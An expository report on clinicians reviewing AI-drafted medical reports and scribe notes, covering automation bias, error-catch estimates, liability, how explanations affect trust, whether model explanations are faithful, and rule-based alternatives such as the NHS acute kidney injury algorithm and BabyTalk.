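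Experience made a bigger difference in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, in which nine readers looked for bulging arteries on 20 brain scans, with and without AI. On scans where the AI had marked a false aneurysm, inexperienced readers rated the scan "unremarkable" in 7 of 30 readings with AI and 19 of 30 without it. Very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 both times. With so few readers, the difference between the two experiments could be due to chance, but both suggest that a hospital should not leave junior doctors to check drafts alone.

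*The Impact of AI Assistance on Radiology Reporting* (Acosta, Dogra and colleagues, 2024) tested complete draft reports and had a more reassuring result. The researchers had GPT-4 write simulated drafts for 20 chest CT scans and insert one to three errors into half of them. One radiologist and two residents edited either a draft or a standard template describing a normal scan. An independent radiologist then counted the clinically significant errors in the signed reports.

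Reports that began as AI drafts averaged 0.27 such errors, compared with 0.38 for those that began as templates. That is about eight errors in 30 reports and 11 in 29, a difference that chance could easily explain. Median reporting time fell from 573 to 435 seconds. The researchers do not report what share of the planted errors survived, so their results do not give a catch rate. Four of the seven authors worked part-time for a radiology AI company.

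Expert review also worked well in a randomised trial of AMIE, a medical language model. According to *A large language model for complex cardiology care*, general cardiologists reported clinically significant hallucinations in 6.5 percent of its responses. Cardiologists overseeing the model caught most of the hallucinations, and together they and the model made fewer errors overall. The 6.5 percent figure excludes any hallucinations the cardiologists didn't notice, because it comes from their own reports.

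### Draft X-ray reports in live use

The strongest case for letting clinicians edit AI drafts comes from Northwestern Medicine, a health system in the Chicago area. Its researchers built a model that drafts a report for any plain X-ray within seconds. Radiologists could select a template containing the draft and edit it in their usual reporting software. *Efficiency and Quality of Generative AI–Assisted Radiograph Reporting* (Huang, Wittbrodt and colleagues, June 2025) compared 11,980 reports written using the model to 11,980 that the same radiologists had written before they began using it.

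| Measure | Without the model | With the model |
|---|---|---|
| Average time per report | 189.2 seconds | 159.8 seconds |
| Reports with a later correction (addendum) | 16 of 11,980 | 17 of 11,980 |
| Clinical accuracy in peer review | 400 reports | 400 reports; no significant difference |

The time saved was 15.5 percent. A comparison group of radiologists who did not use the model showed no change in speed over the same period, which makes it less likely that something else at the hospitals caused the improvement. In the peer review, other radiologists rated the reports without knowing which had started as AI drafts, and found no significant difference in omissions between those reports and the rest.

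The radiologists seem to have checked the drafts before signing them. The median rewording was equivalent to 31 percent of the draft's words for chest X-rays and 63 percent for other X-rays, although some changes were probably stylistic. The radiologists had good reason to keep looking at the images, because in a separate part of the study the model's reports missed nine of 33 unexpected collapsed lungs that radiologists had considered important enough to report to the clinical team. Eight of the nine were small, suspected or uncertain.

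Huang and colleagues did not assign the drafts at random, so the radiologists may have chosen to use them for particular kinds of cases. The reviewers agreed only fairly well, which makes a small difference in accuracy harder to detect. Addenda record only the errors that someone later noticed. Several of the researchers had patents or patent applications.

Even so, the study is useful to hospitals, because signed reports at Northwestern apparently did not get worse when radiologists started from AI drafts. The result may not carry over to scribes. A radiologist has the image on the screen while editing, but a doctor who signs a consultation note at the end of a clinic may have only a fading memory of what the patient said.

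### How many faulty reports clinicians sign

A rough calculation shows how many faulty drafts clinicians can miss. Suppose a scribe writes 100 drafts and 31 contain an error, the rate that Fox and colleagues found under their strict standard. Clinicians read 70 percent of the drafts in full, as in the Romanian survey, and correct 80 percent of the faulty drafts they read in full. The 80 percent figure is an assumption, not a measurement.

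Clinicians would then read 21.7 of the 31 faulty drafts and correct 17.4 of them. They would sign the other 13.6, or about 14, with an error still in the text. If r is the share of drafts they read in full and c is the share of faulty drafts that a full reading corrects, the general formula is:

faulty reports signed = 31 × (1 − r × c)

The table shows how the result changes with both shares, rounded to whole reports.

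| A full reading corrects | 50% of drafts read | 70% read | 90% read | All read |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% of faulty drafts | 28 | 27 | 25 | 25 |
| 50% of faulty drafts | 23 | 20 | 17 | 16 |
| 80% of faulty drafts | 19 | 14 | 9 | 6 |
| 100% of faulty drafts | 16 | 9 | 3 | 0 |

If clinicians read only 70 percent of drafts, they will sign about nine faulty reports even if they catch every error in the ones they read. Under the 80 percent assumption, a hospital would gain more by getting clinicians to read every draft than by getting them to catch every error in the drafts they already read. Reading every draft would take up time that the software is supposed to save.

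Little evidence supports the 80 percent figure. *For the record* cites a study in which human review reduced clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6 to 7.8 percent, a cut of 88 percent. At that rate, clinicians would sign 12 faulty reports. But speech-recognition errors are often odd words that stand out, while a generative system's errors usually read smoothly. If clinicians did only as well as the inexperienced radiologists, who rated 20 percent of mammograms correctly when given wrong suggestions, they would sign 27.

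A single catch rate also hides the difference between hallucinations and omissions. In the census, about 15 notes in 100 had an omission, so 16 of the 31 faulty drafts had only other kinds of error. Suppose a full reading corrects 90 percent of those 16 but only 30 percent of the drafts with an omission (both figures are again assumptions). Clinicians would then sign about 12 faulty reports, of which 10 or 11 would have an omission. The share with an omission would rise from about half of the faulty drafts to almost nine-tenths of the faulty signed reports.

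The calculation assumes that clinicians catch no errors when they skim a draft, and that errors are equally common in the drafts they read and the ones they skip. The true number is lower if they skip mainly simple letters, and higher if many drafts contain several errors, because a clinician may correct one and miss another. The inputs also come from different products and countries, so 14 is an illustration, not a forecast for any hospital. Clinicians also make errors in the notes they write themselves, so the figure does not mean 14 more faulty reports than before.

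### Remedies and the evidence for them

Source links within a draft save the clinician from searching for the evidence, but they can also make a wrong answer more convincing. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 dermatology physicians each answered 16 questions alone and then again after seeing an AI system's answer with its sources. Their accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 percent. They also judged whether each source supported the AI's answer.

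The danger arose when the physician was right at first and the AI was wrong. Physicians kept their correct answer in 23 of 25 cases when none of the sources seemed to support the AI's answer, but in only 8 of 23 when at least one did.

The numbers are small, and the researchers did not assign supportive sources at random, so the wrong answers that came with them may have been more plausible for other reasons. The physicians were also answering medical questions, not checking notes. But quotations in AI-written text often support only part of a claim, and a clinician in a hurry could easily take a link to such a quotation as proof. A hospital that buys a product with links should therefore test how often the links support the text, and teach clinicians to open them.

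Another option is to highlight the fields where errors are most dangerous. Allergies and medication are obvious candidates, as they were the largest group of errors in the census. Similarly, the software in the CT experiment highlighted every abnormal finding in the draft, whether or not it was correct. Acosta and colleagues did not test the highlighting separately, so its effect is unknown. It would have drawn attention to false findings but not to missed ones, because a draft that misses a tumour contains only a sentence describing the area as normal. Highlighting a field even when it is empty, such as "follow-up tests: none recorded", might help with omissions. In the kidney case, it would at least have given the resident a reason to stop and check.

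Spot audits can show a hospital how many errors get through, but they cannot protect every patient. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* describes a two-month pilot in which 31 physicians used an AI scribe for 7,545 notes and assessed 356 of them, or 4.7 percent. They looked for accidental inclusions, accidental omissions, hallucinations and bias, and scored each error from 0 to 5 for the harm it could cause if uncorrected. To measure how well clinicians catch errors before signing, a hospital would have to compare both the drafts and the signed notes with the transcript.

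If 14 percent of 7,545 signed notes were faulty, a random audit of 356 notes would include about 50 of the 1,056 or so faulty ones. The rest would stay in patients' records unless the audit revealed a pattern that the hospital could trace. Auditors would find more errors per hour if they chose some notes by risk, such as those with a new drug or a pending test. But the hospital should report those results separately, because including them would exaggerate the overall error rate.

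Edit rates are easier to monitor, since the software can calculate them for every note, and the vendor supplied one in the same pilot. But they are hard to interpret on their own. A clinician who changes 2 percent of the text may have excellent drafts or may not be reading them. The surgeon who left in the one-week advice would have had a low edit rate despite disagreeing with the draft. A high rate can also mislead, because a clinician may spend several minutes improving the style and still miss a wrong dose.

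The edit rate is more useful when a hospital also looks at audit results and the time between opening and signing a draft. An audit could sensibly start with a doctor who signs long discharge summaries within 20 seconds and rarely edits them. If a whole department suddenly edits much less after a software update, either the drafts have improved or people have stopped checking them, and an audit can show which.

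*Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, from 2017, reviews earlier attempts to reduce automation bias by teaching people about it, exposing them to automation failures and prompting them to verify the output. These attempts had little success. Some people looked at the information that would have revealed the error and still failed to notice it. More accurate software can make the problem worse, because people who rarely see an error become less likely to catch one.

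Stoiacovici and colleagues nevertheless recommend showing clinicians realistic omissions and hallucinations in their own language, and telling them to check discharge summaries and referral letters against the source record. This training is more specific than a general warning about automation bias, so it may work better, but their survey did not test it. A hospital could measure the effect by planting errors in practice drafts that involve no real patients, before and after the training. It could then replace the assumed 80 percent catch rate with its own estimate.

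### Who is liable for a signed error

Experts told Brady (2026) that in the United States, the clinician who signs a report is generally responsible for its errors, even if software wrote them (*Why AI scribes are a malpractice risk, according to experts*). As of September 2026, no malpractice case involving an AI scribe was public, though Bill Satterwhite, a physician and lawyer, told Brady that this "doesn't mean there are zero". Without a public judgment, it remains uncertain how courts will divide responsibility among the clinician, the hospital and the vendor.

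In a malpractice claim, a patient usually has to show that the clinician's care fell below an acceptable standard and that this caused the harm. The kidney patient's lawyer would point to the 22 seconds in the log and argue that a careful doctor would have compared the letter with the transcript. The resident might reply that they weren't on the ward round and that nobody told them about a further test.

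That reply could shift attention to the hospital, which decided who would sign the letters and how much time they would have. Hospitals are commonly liable for the negligence of the doctors they employ, and a patient may sue the hospital instead of the resident, or sue both. The clinician who signs is therefore not necessarily the only one liable.

The vendor may be harder to hold liable. It can argue that its instructions told clinicians to review every draft, and its contract may limit what the hospital can recover. In the EU, a new Product Liability Directive is due to apply to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It explicitly covers software and lets injured people claim compensation for a defect without proving that the manufacturer was negligent. They would still have to show that the product was defective and that the defect caused the harm. In the kidney case, proving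 this would depend heavily on whether the hospital and the vendor had kept the transcript and the raw draft.

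## How explanations affect clinicians' trust

Clinicians do not check every draft in full. Regulators have encouraged developers to explain their software's output so that users can catch its mistakes. Many clinicians want these explanations and say they would trust the software more if they had them. But more trust helps patients only if clinicians still notice when the software is wrong.

### Trust and appropriate reliance

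Trust here means a clinician's willingness to rely on the software. Reliance is appropriate when the clinician accepts correct statements and rejects incorrect ones. As a hypothetical example, suppose clinicians review 100 statements without explanations and a similar 100 with them, and that 80 statements in each set are correct.

| | Clinician accepts | Clinician rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Statement is right | 66 without explanations, 72 with | 14 without, 8 with |
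| Statement is wrong | 8 without explanations, 16 with | 12 without, 4 with |

With explanations, clinicians trust the statements more and accept 88 of them instead of 74. But they judge only 76 correctly, down from 78, and they accept twice as many wrong ones. A wrong statement in the record can harm a patient, whereas rejecting a correct one usually leads only to a minute of checking.

Too little trust also causes harm. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, a 2026 review, points out that clinicians can make worse decisions by ignoring correct advice as well as by following incorrect advice.

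### What clinicians say

Darla, Miltz and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support*, surveyed 57 intensive-care and emergency clinicians at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta. All rated transparency as important or very important, and 79 percent agreed that understanding how AI generates its outputs increases their trust. Only 47 percent agreed that AI provides reliable insights. Three-quarters would trust AI recommendations for a stable patient on a ward, but only 44 percent would for a critically ill patient in intensive care.

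The researchers also showed 11 clinicians pairs of mock alerts recommending a different intravenous fluid. Seven preferred a thorough explanation with a link to the supporting study, and eight preferred an alert that did not mention AI. They may have cared more about the medical reasons for the recommendation than about the system behind it, but the alerts in each pair differed in several ways. Only 22 of the 57 survey respondents had used AI in clinical practice, so many answers describe how people expect to react.

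For *Responsible Clinical AI in Dentistry*, Mihut, Pantea and colleagues (2026) surveyed 287 people in Romania, including dentists, lawyers, forensic physicians and healthcare administrators. Between 84 and 91 percent supported each of a group of safeguards, which included refusing to trust a system whose outputs they could not verify. The respondents were not a random sample, so the percentages may not hold for Romanian dentistry as a whole. A dentist can verify an output without understanding the model, for example by checking a sentence about a tooth against the X-ray.

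Interviews give a better idea of which explanations clinicians find useful. In *Advancing Human-Centered AI in Clinical Decision Support*, Wu, Vera and colleagues (2026) showed 16 HIV-care staff in South Carolina a prototype that displayed a patient's risk of treatment failure and the factors behind it. The staff interpreted the prediction through familiar measures such as the amount of virus in the blood. They also considered patients' social circumstances central to their own judgement of risk. Their trust was conditional and developed over time, and they wanted a prediction to suggest something they could do for the patient.

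Kelly, Bhardwaj and colleagues interviewed psychologists at a Danish online clinic as they used a model that predicts which of four treatments suits a patient (*Investigating How Clinicians Form Trust in an AI-Based Mental Health Model*, 2025). The psychologists valued seeing the evidence for and against each prediction, and how uncertain the model was. They were willing to rely on it for low-risk work, such as screening before an interview, if there were safeguards such as a flag for suicide risk. They also wanted continuing data on its performance, which an explanation of a single prediction can't provide.

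Most of this research concerns decision support, where software predicts or recommends something, rather than report drafting. Clinicians need different things from an explanation in each case. They can't look up whether a patient's HIV treatment will fail next year, so the model's reasons are among the few things they can examine. However, a clinician who doubts "ibuprofen stopped" in a draft letter can check the medication record.

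### What explanations do in experiments

Rosenbacke, Melhus and colleagues (2024), in *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians’ Trust in AI*, found ten studies that measured the effect of explanations on clinicians' trust. Trust rose in five and did not change significantly in three. In the other two, it could rise or fall, depending on how complex and coherent the explanations were. The evidence was weak. Every study had a moderate or higher risk of bias, and one had only two physicians. In a study of chemotherapy prescribing, 41 practitioners were more inclined to accept recommendations that came with explanations, but the explanations did not help them identify incorrect ones.

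The literature search for that review ended in March 2023. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a 2026 review, reports that trust or confidence increased in 24 of 33 assessments, and diagnostic performance improved in 23 of 34 studies. Many of the performance studies compared clinicians before and after they received AI help, so some of the improvement may have come from the AI's answer rather than its explanation.

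*Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* separated the effect of the AI's answer from that of its explanation by showing clinicians the answer first and the explanation later. The explanations raised trust by about 18 percent but did not make clinicians significantly more accurate than they were with the AI's answer alone. Trust scores averaged 6.95 when the system was confident and 6.96 when it was not, even though the display showed the difference. Scores varied much more with agreement, averaging 7.55 when clinicians shared the AI's diagnosis and 4.8 when they did not.

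The clearest test with a faulty model is the randomised trial in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023). The researchers asked 457 American clinicians to judge whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease had caused patients' breathing failure. Some of the AI predictions they saw came from models that the researchers had deliberately biased, including one that gave a high probability of pneumonia to patients aged 80 or older. Half the clinicians also saw a heat map, a coloured overlay showing which parts of the X-ray had most influenced the model.

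| Help from the AI | Change from baseline accuracy of 73.0% |
|---|---|
| Standard model, no explanation | +2.9 percentage points |
| Standard model with heat map | +4.4 points |
| Biased model, no explanation | −11.3 points |
| Biased model with heat map | −9.1 points |

The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes a model whose heat maps highlighted signs of age, such as low bone density, instead of the lungs. This should have exposed the fault, but some clinicians still diagnosed pneumonia. Heat maps recovered only 2.3 points of the accuracy lost to the biased model, a difference that could be due to chance. The confidence interval (−2.7 to 7.2 points) allows for a modest benefit, but even the upper limit would not make up for the harm from the biased model.

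Written explanations are closer to what a language model could attach to a report. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 101 American radiologists 20 cases each, with images. One group worked alone. The others saw GPT-4's output as one diagnosis with little or no explanation, a ranked list of five diagnoses with short justifications, or one diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. The ranges in the table show how acceptance varied depending on whether the explanation itself was correct.

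| What radiologists saw | GPT-4's first diagnosis was right | Accepted it when right | Accepted it when wrong | Accuracy compared with working alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis only | 75% | 81–90% | 25–31% | +5.0 points (not significant) |
| Five ranked diagnoses | 65% | 75–88% | 63–80% | +2.5 points (not significant) |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 91–94% | 30% | +12.2 points |

Radiologists who saw a ranked list of five diagnoses from GPT-4 accepted wrong first suggestions more than twice as often as the other groups. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that such a list makes it harder to think of a diagnosis that isn't on it. GPT-4 was wrong on different cases in each format, so differences between the cases may explain some of the gap. Radiologists rated all the formats about equally helpful, so a satisfaction survey would not have revealed the problem.

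Step-by-step reasoning produced the best results, which the researchers attribute to radiologists being better able to spot errors. Their figures support this only in comparison with the ranked list. Radiologists accepted about 30 percent of wrong diagnoses with step-by-step reasoning, and 25 to 31 percent with almost no explanation. The main difference was that they accepted more correct diagnoses with step-by-step reasoning. They accepted 94 percent of correct diagnoses when the reasoning was wrong and 91 percent when it was right, which suggests that many did not examine the reasoning closely.

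GPT-4 was also more accurate when it wrote out its reasoning, so radiologists in that group had better advice to follow. Their advantage remained after the researchers adjusted for GPT-4's accuracy, but disappeared when the analysis included only cases where all three formats were right or all three were wrong. However, this restriction excluded the cases where the format could have mattered most.

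*Optimal presentation of decision explanations* (Chu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared four ways of displaying an AI's reasons to 22 general practitioners diagnosing lung disease. The doctors gave highlighted text the highest trust scores, but the format had no significant effect on their accuracy. That result is weak evidence about harder cases, because accuracy was already 95.5 percent with the less reliable version of the AI and 97.5 percent with the more reliable one.

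In some settings, explanations can help clinicians judge when to rely on AI. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations in Medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2026) describes an experiment in which radiologists looking for lung lesions were 4.7 percentage points more accurate with heat maps than with the AI's answer alone. They were more likely to follow correct predictions and to overrule wrong ones. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a 2026 review, identifies 11 studies out of 57 in which clinicians' trust matched the AI's competence, though three of the 11 also reported over-reliance or a similar bias.

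The order in which clinicians see information may matter as much as the explanation. *AI interventions as hypothesis cues* (2026) argues that an explanation can lead people to search for evidence that fits the model's answer, particularly under time pressure. Asking people for their own judgement before they see the AI's answer can reduce over-reliance. For a draft letter, this could mean asking the doctor to enter the follow-up plan before the draft appears. In the invented kidney case, a doctor who had been on the ward round might then have written down the repeat blood test that the draft omitted.

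### Whether explainability is necessary

Researchers disagree about whether medical AI has to be explainable. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* (Blackman and Veerapen, 2025) reviewed 34 publications on the question and found neither a consensus nor a trend towards one.

Supporters of requiring explanations appeal first to accountability. Doctors have to justify their decisions, and if a system gives no reasons, they have nothing to examine when its output conflicts with their judgment. They might then follow the software to avoid blame. Opponents reply that a system's tested accuracy can be reason enough to rely on it. But average accuracy cannot settle a disagreement about one patient, particularly if the doctor has information that the software lacks.

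Consent is a weaker argument for requiring explainability. Supporters hold that patients cannot properly agree to treatment if nobody can explain the recommendation behind it. Blackman and Veerapen reply that doctors already treat illnesses whose causes are unknown, and that patients consent on the basis of benefits and risks. A doctor who uses an opaque tool alongside other evidence can still explain their own reasons. This reply fails if the doctor merely repeats the software's recommendation.

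People who argue that explanations help catch errors often cite a model that treated asthma as protection against severe pneumonia. Patients with asthma had done well because hospitals gave them intensive care, so a hospital that followed the model might have sent home the people who most needed treatment. Someone who could see how the model used asthma would notice the mistake. Alex London, a prominent opponent of requiring explanations, replies that even a simple system would have learned that asthma was dangerous if it had been given fuller information about treatment. That is probably true, but someone first has to notice that the information is missing.

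London argues more broadly that medicine should put accuracy first. Doctors prescribe lithium and paracetamol without fully understanding how they work, because trials and experience show that they work. On this view, rigorous testing should be enough to justify using software too, and choosing a less accurate model because it is easier to explain would lead to deaths.

Supporters of explainable AI reply that a drug's effects vary much less between hospitals than a model's performance does. One model for detecting diabetic eye disease had outperformed specialists during development, but poor lighting at a hospital in Thailand made many of the photographs unusable. Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025), in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*, add that hospitals let only trained specialists operate X-ray machines because the operator has to understand how a complex device can fail. Blackman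 and Veerapen respond that better testing would reveal problems like the one in Thailand, and that an explainable model can also fail in a new hospital. They seem to be right about the Thai case, since an explanation would not have made the photographs usable.

They also argue that requiring explainability can never improve the best achievable accuracy. If E is the set of explainable models and M is the set of all models, then E is part of M, so:

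best accuracy in E ≤ best accuracy in M

This is correct, but interpretable models may be as accurate as less interpretable ones, and hospitals choose among the products on sale, not among all possible models. Cinà and colleagues cite an interpretable model for predicting stroke that matched the most accurate machine-learning methods. Whether explainability reduces accuracy therefore has to be measured for each task.

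A separate objection is that current explanations mislead people. Many are post hoc, which means a second method produces them after the model has answered, by approximating how the model behaves. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that such an explanation must be wrong somewhere, because a completely faithful one would be equivalent to the model and could replace it. In one study, explanation methods produced reassuring explanations even for untrained models.

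Hatherley and colleagues answer that an approximation can be useful. Scientists learn from simplified models that are literally false, and human experts often give reasons that do not match how they reached a judgement. Doctors who can predict how a system's output would change with different inputs understand something useful about it, even if they cannot follow its calculations. This is a good defence of explanations that researchers have tested with users, but it does not justify adding an untested one and assuming it makes the product safer.

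Critics and supporters of explanations disagree less when the user is a developer or an auditor. Cinà and colleagues summarise one of the best-known critiques, *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence* (Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam, 2021), as arguing that explanations can help people study a model's general behaviour but are unreliable for individual patients, because users cannot tell whether a particular explanation makes sense. *Trust and accuracy*, the Schwartz Reisman Institute's report on a talk by Ghassemi, also recommends using explanations to audit and monitor systems. Cinà and colleagues agree that developers can use explanations to discard implausible models before a trial, but they want clinicians to have explanations too.

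Validation cannot be enough for clinical reports at current error rates, because it measures how often a product is wrong but not which notes contain errors. Even if a hospital knew that 31 in 100 notes contained an error, its clinicians would still have to find them. To do so, they need evidence about each statement, which an explanation of how the model works internally may not provide.

### Why feature attribution says little about a paragraph

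Feature attribution is the usual way to explain a predictive model. It divides a prediction among the model's inputs, or features, according to how much each contributed. Suppose a model estimates a patient's risk of kidney injury from two facts: the patient takes ibuprofen and is over 75. It would estimate an average risk of 10 percent if it had neither fact. The estimate would be 16 percent with ibuprofen alone, 14 percent with age alone and 30 percent with both.

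A common method called SHAP averages each fact's effect over every order in which the program could receive the facts. Ibuprofen adds 6 percentage points if it comes first (from 10 to 16) and 16 if it comes second (from 14 to 30), an average of 11. Age adds 4 points if it comes first and 14 if it comes second, an average of 9. The two averages add up to the whole increase from 10 to 30 percent. A doctor can compare these contributions with what they know about the patient. But the contributions describe the model's behaviour, not the cause of the disease, and Liu and colleagues want the display to make that clear.

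The method works here because it has to explain only one number and each input has a clear meaning. Cinà and colleagues note that images already cause difficulties because a single pixel means nothing by itself. Highlighting a kidney in an image does not show whether the model recognised the kidney or something else in the same place.

A generated letter is even harder to explain this way. A model makes roughly 400 predictions to write a 300-word letter, one for each token. If the transcript and records contain 2,000 tokens, a full attribution would have 800,000 weights, and more to cover the influence of the letter's earlier words on its later ones. Software could add up the weights for each sentence, but the totals would still measure influence, and a passage in the records can influence a sentence without supporting it.

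One of the scribes that Fox and colleagues tested recorded an aspirin allergy when the patient's answer about allergies was inaudible. Attribution might show, perhaps correctly, that the clinician's question strongly influenced that sentence, but the question is not evidence that the patient has an allergy. Attribution also needs some output to explain, so it offers no obvious place to start when something is missing from the letter, such as a repeat blood test.

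### A model's account of its own reasoning

A clinician could instead ask the language model why it wrote a sentence. The model writes its answer after the draft, so the answer played no part in producing the text. It may therefore be medically correct but not faithful, as with "stage 1" in the kidney draft.

Reasoning that the model writes before its answer is more promising, because it becomes part of the input for what follows and can affect the answer. It still may not be what determined the answer. In the trial by Spitzer and colleagues, GPT-4 sometimes gave a correct diagnosis after incorrect step-by-step reasoning. The mistake may have been in a step that made no difference, or the model may have reached the diagnosis in a way the text did not describe. Spitzer and colleagues caution that language models' explanations can be unfaithful, in which case they are of little help in verifying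 how a model reasoned.

A tester can look for unfaithful explanations by changing the input. Suppose the model's explanation for writing "acute kidney injury, stage 1" is that creatinine rose 1.83-fold. The tester removes both creatinine values and reruns the model many times. If the label keeps appearing, perhaps because an earlier note contains it, the stated reason was probably not the full explanation. The test is not conclusive, because the model may use the creatinine values when they are present and the earlier note when they are not.

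Clinicians cannot run such tests for every sentence, and fluent explanations may make them less inclined to check. *Augmentation or erosion?* says that confident, well-written text may increase automation bias, but cites no study that tested this directly. Until there is better evidence, a model's explanation of its reasoning is most useful as a list of things to check. For example, if it mentions two creatinine values, the clinician can look them up.

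### Explaining generated text through its sources

Liu and colleagues propose explaining generated text by making it traceable to its sources. They use two dialysis services at a hospital in Taiwan to contrast this with explaining a prediction. The first predicts whether a patient's blood pressure will fall dangerously low within the next hour, and shows clinicians the risk, recent blood-pressure trends and how much each feature contributed. The second generates text to support doctors on their dialysis rounds. Doctors would check the text against its sources, and if those are insufficient, the software should decline to write the statement or ask a person for the missing information.

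Feature attribution and self-explanations are meant to show why the model produced a sentence, whereas a source link shows the evidence for it. A clinician deciding whether to sign a report needs the evidence more. An engineer who wants to know why a product keeps inventing allergies still has to study the model, its instructions and the audio it received.

The proposal is plausible, but Liu and colleagues present it as a specification and do not claim that the generative service has every control they describe. Doctors have used the service since April 2024 without prospective clinical validation. Source links can also raise trust in a wrong answer, as Chanda and colleagues found with dermatology physicians.

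A hospital that already trains clinicians on practice drafts with planted errors could add links to some of the drafts and count how many right and wrong statements clinicians accept with and without links. If the links led clinicians to accept more of both, the hospital would have to change how it displayed the links, even if clinicians liked them.

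## Choosing between rules, a generative model and a mixed system

Software can write some sentences in a report without a language model. If it derives "acute kidney injury, stage 1" from a written rule, the rule is a faithful explanation of the sentence, and a clinician can check the result with a calculator. But someone has to write a rule for everything the report might need to contain, and much clinical information is recorded as speech or free text, which rules handle badly. Many developers therefore combine rules with a language model.

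### How rules produce a sentence

A rule-based system cleans the data, derives findings from them, selects the findings worth reporting and fills in templates. For the invented kidney patient, cleaning means fetching the creatinine results, removing duplicates and converting the units. Some laboratories report creatinine in mg/dL, and 92 µmol/L is equal to 1.04 mg/dL. If the system read 1.04 as µmol/L, it would calculate a 160-fold rise, so it also needs a check that rejects impossible values.

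England has a national rule for the next step, NHS England's *Acute Kidney Injury (AKI) Algorithm*, which runs inside laboratories' computer systems. Johnson, Hounkpatin and colleagues (2017), in *Using a linked database for epidemiology across the primary and secondary care divide*, set out its arithmetic. The program divides the new creatinine result by the lowest result from the past 7 days, and also by the median of the results from 8 to 365 days ago. It then applies the higher of the two ratios:

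| Higher ratio | Output |
|---|---|
| Below 1.5, but with a rise of more than 26 µmol/L within 48 hours | Stage 1 |
| At least 1.5 and below 2 | Stage 1 |
| At least 2 and below 3 | Stage 2 |
| At least 3, or at least 1.5 with a result of 354 µmol/L or more | Stage 3 |

The patient's only earlier result is 92, and 168/92 = 1.83. This ratio falls in the second row, a rule called "AKI 1 (High RVR)", where RVR stands for reference value ratio, so the program outputs "stage 1". The rule also fixes the choice of baseline, so a reader can tell why the program compared 168 with 92.

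Another rule selects what to report, for example any new kidney injury and any drug from a list of kidney-harming drugs if staff stopped it in the past two days. The last step puts the results into the template "Acute kidney injury, stage …; … stopped".

### What an auditor can check

An auditor can redo each of these steps by hand. If a generative model wrote the same sentence, the auditor could still determine whether it was correct, but not how the model produced it.

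| Auditor's question | Rule-based system | Generative model |
|---|---|---|
| Which data produced "stage 1"? | The two results that the program fetched | The log contains everything the model received, but not what it relied on |
| Is the reasoning correct? | Repeat the division and look up the band | Work out the stage separately, since there is no calculation to inspect |
| Would it be right for other patients? | Test values on either side of each threshold | Test many cases several times each, and estimate an error rate |
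| What did the last update change? | Compare the old and new rules | Repeat the tests, because a new model or prompt can affect any sentence |
| Why is the repeat blood test missing? | No rule covers requests that someone made aloud | The log shows that the model received the request and omitted it, but not why |

An auditor can test the thresholds with very few cases. If the only earlier result is 92 and the two samples were taken less than 48 hours apart, new results of 118, 119, 183 and 184 should produce no alert, stage 1, stage 1 and stage 2, respectively. If a rule-based system passes these four tests, the auditor doesn't need to test 150, but a language model could pass all four and still get 150 wrong.

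Such tests also show that small differences in timing can determine whether the rule produces an alert. In the log of the kidney case, the samples were 47 hours and 55 minutes apart. If the second had been ten minutes later, a result of 119 would have produced no alert. Johnson and colleagues applied the rule to a regional database in which many results had no time of day. They had to count two calendar days instead of 48 hours, which may have produced too many alerts.

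Outsiders can audit a published rule on a large scale. In *Consistency of alerts*, Aylward, Casula and colleagues (2024) wrote their own version of the kidney algorithm, ran it on 9.1 million results from 29 English laboratories, and compared its output with the alerts the laboratories had reported. The overall agreement score was 0.98, where 1 is perfect agreement, and 26 laboratories scored above 0.8. The other three scored between 0.17 and 0.23, mainly because they had reported kidney injury where the researchers' version found none.

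Two of those three used software from a supplier whose product agreed well with the national rule overall, so the fault was probably in the local set-up. In an earlier survey that Aylward and colleagues cite, at least 11 percent of laboratories said they used an in-house algorithm instead of the national one. A hospital therefore has to audit the code it runs as well as the rule that code is meant to implement.

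### BabyTalk and the neonatal ward

BabyTalk, a British research project, tried to use rules to write much longer texts. One of its systems, BT-Nurse, summarised a 12-hour nursing shift for babies in intensive care at the Royal Infirmary of Edinburgh. According to Hunter, Freer and colleagues in *BT-Nurse*, the software read heart rate and other signals second by second, along with the observations, drugs and treatments that staff had entered. It removed false readings and picked out events such as a slowing heart.

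The researchers worked with a consultant neonatologist and a senior nurse to derive rules that estimated how important each event was and linked causes to effects. BT-Nurse then chose a few key events, built a paragraph around each and turned the result into grammatical English. It also filled some gaps in the record. For example, if nobody had entered when a baby received a breathing tube, it estimated the time from the hourly ventilator readings. A rule-based report can therefore state something that nobody recorded, though an auditor can find the rule responsible.

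In 165 trials, 54 nurses assessed summaries about babies in their care. They agreed that the text was understandable in 90 percent of the trials, accurate in 70 percent and helpful in 59 percent. Most of the other responses were neutral, and nurses called the summary inaccurate in only 5.5 percent of the trials.

Nurses' comments on BT-Nurse's summaries identified missing content 109 times and incorrect content 46 times. Some of the missing content was outside the project's scope, because BT-Nurse covered only two of the ten body systems that such summaries report on. But one nurse wrote that the summary of a very small baby should have mentioned the size of the breathing tube, 2.0. BT-Nurse never reported tube sizes because they seldom matter. The developers could add a rule for very small babies, but only after someone had noticed the omission. Most of the incorrect content came from ordinary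 software bugs. For example, the program misread a database table and listed problems that staff had already resolved.

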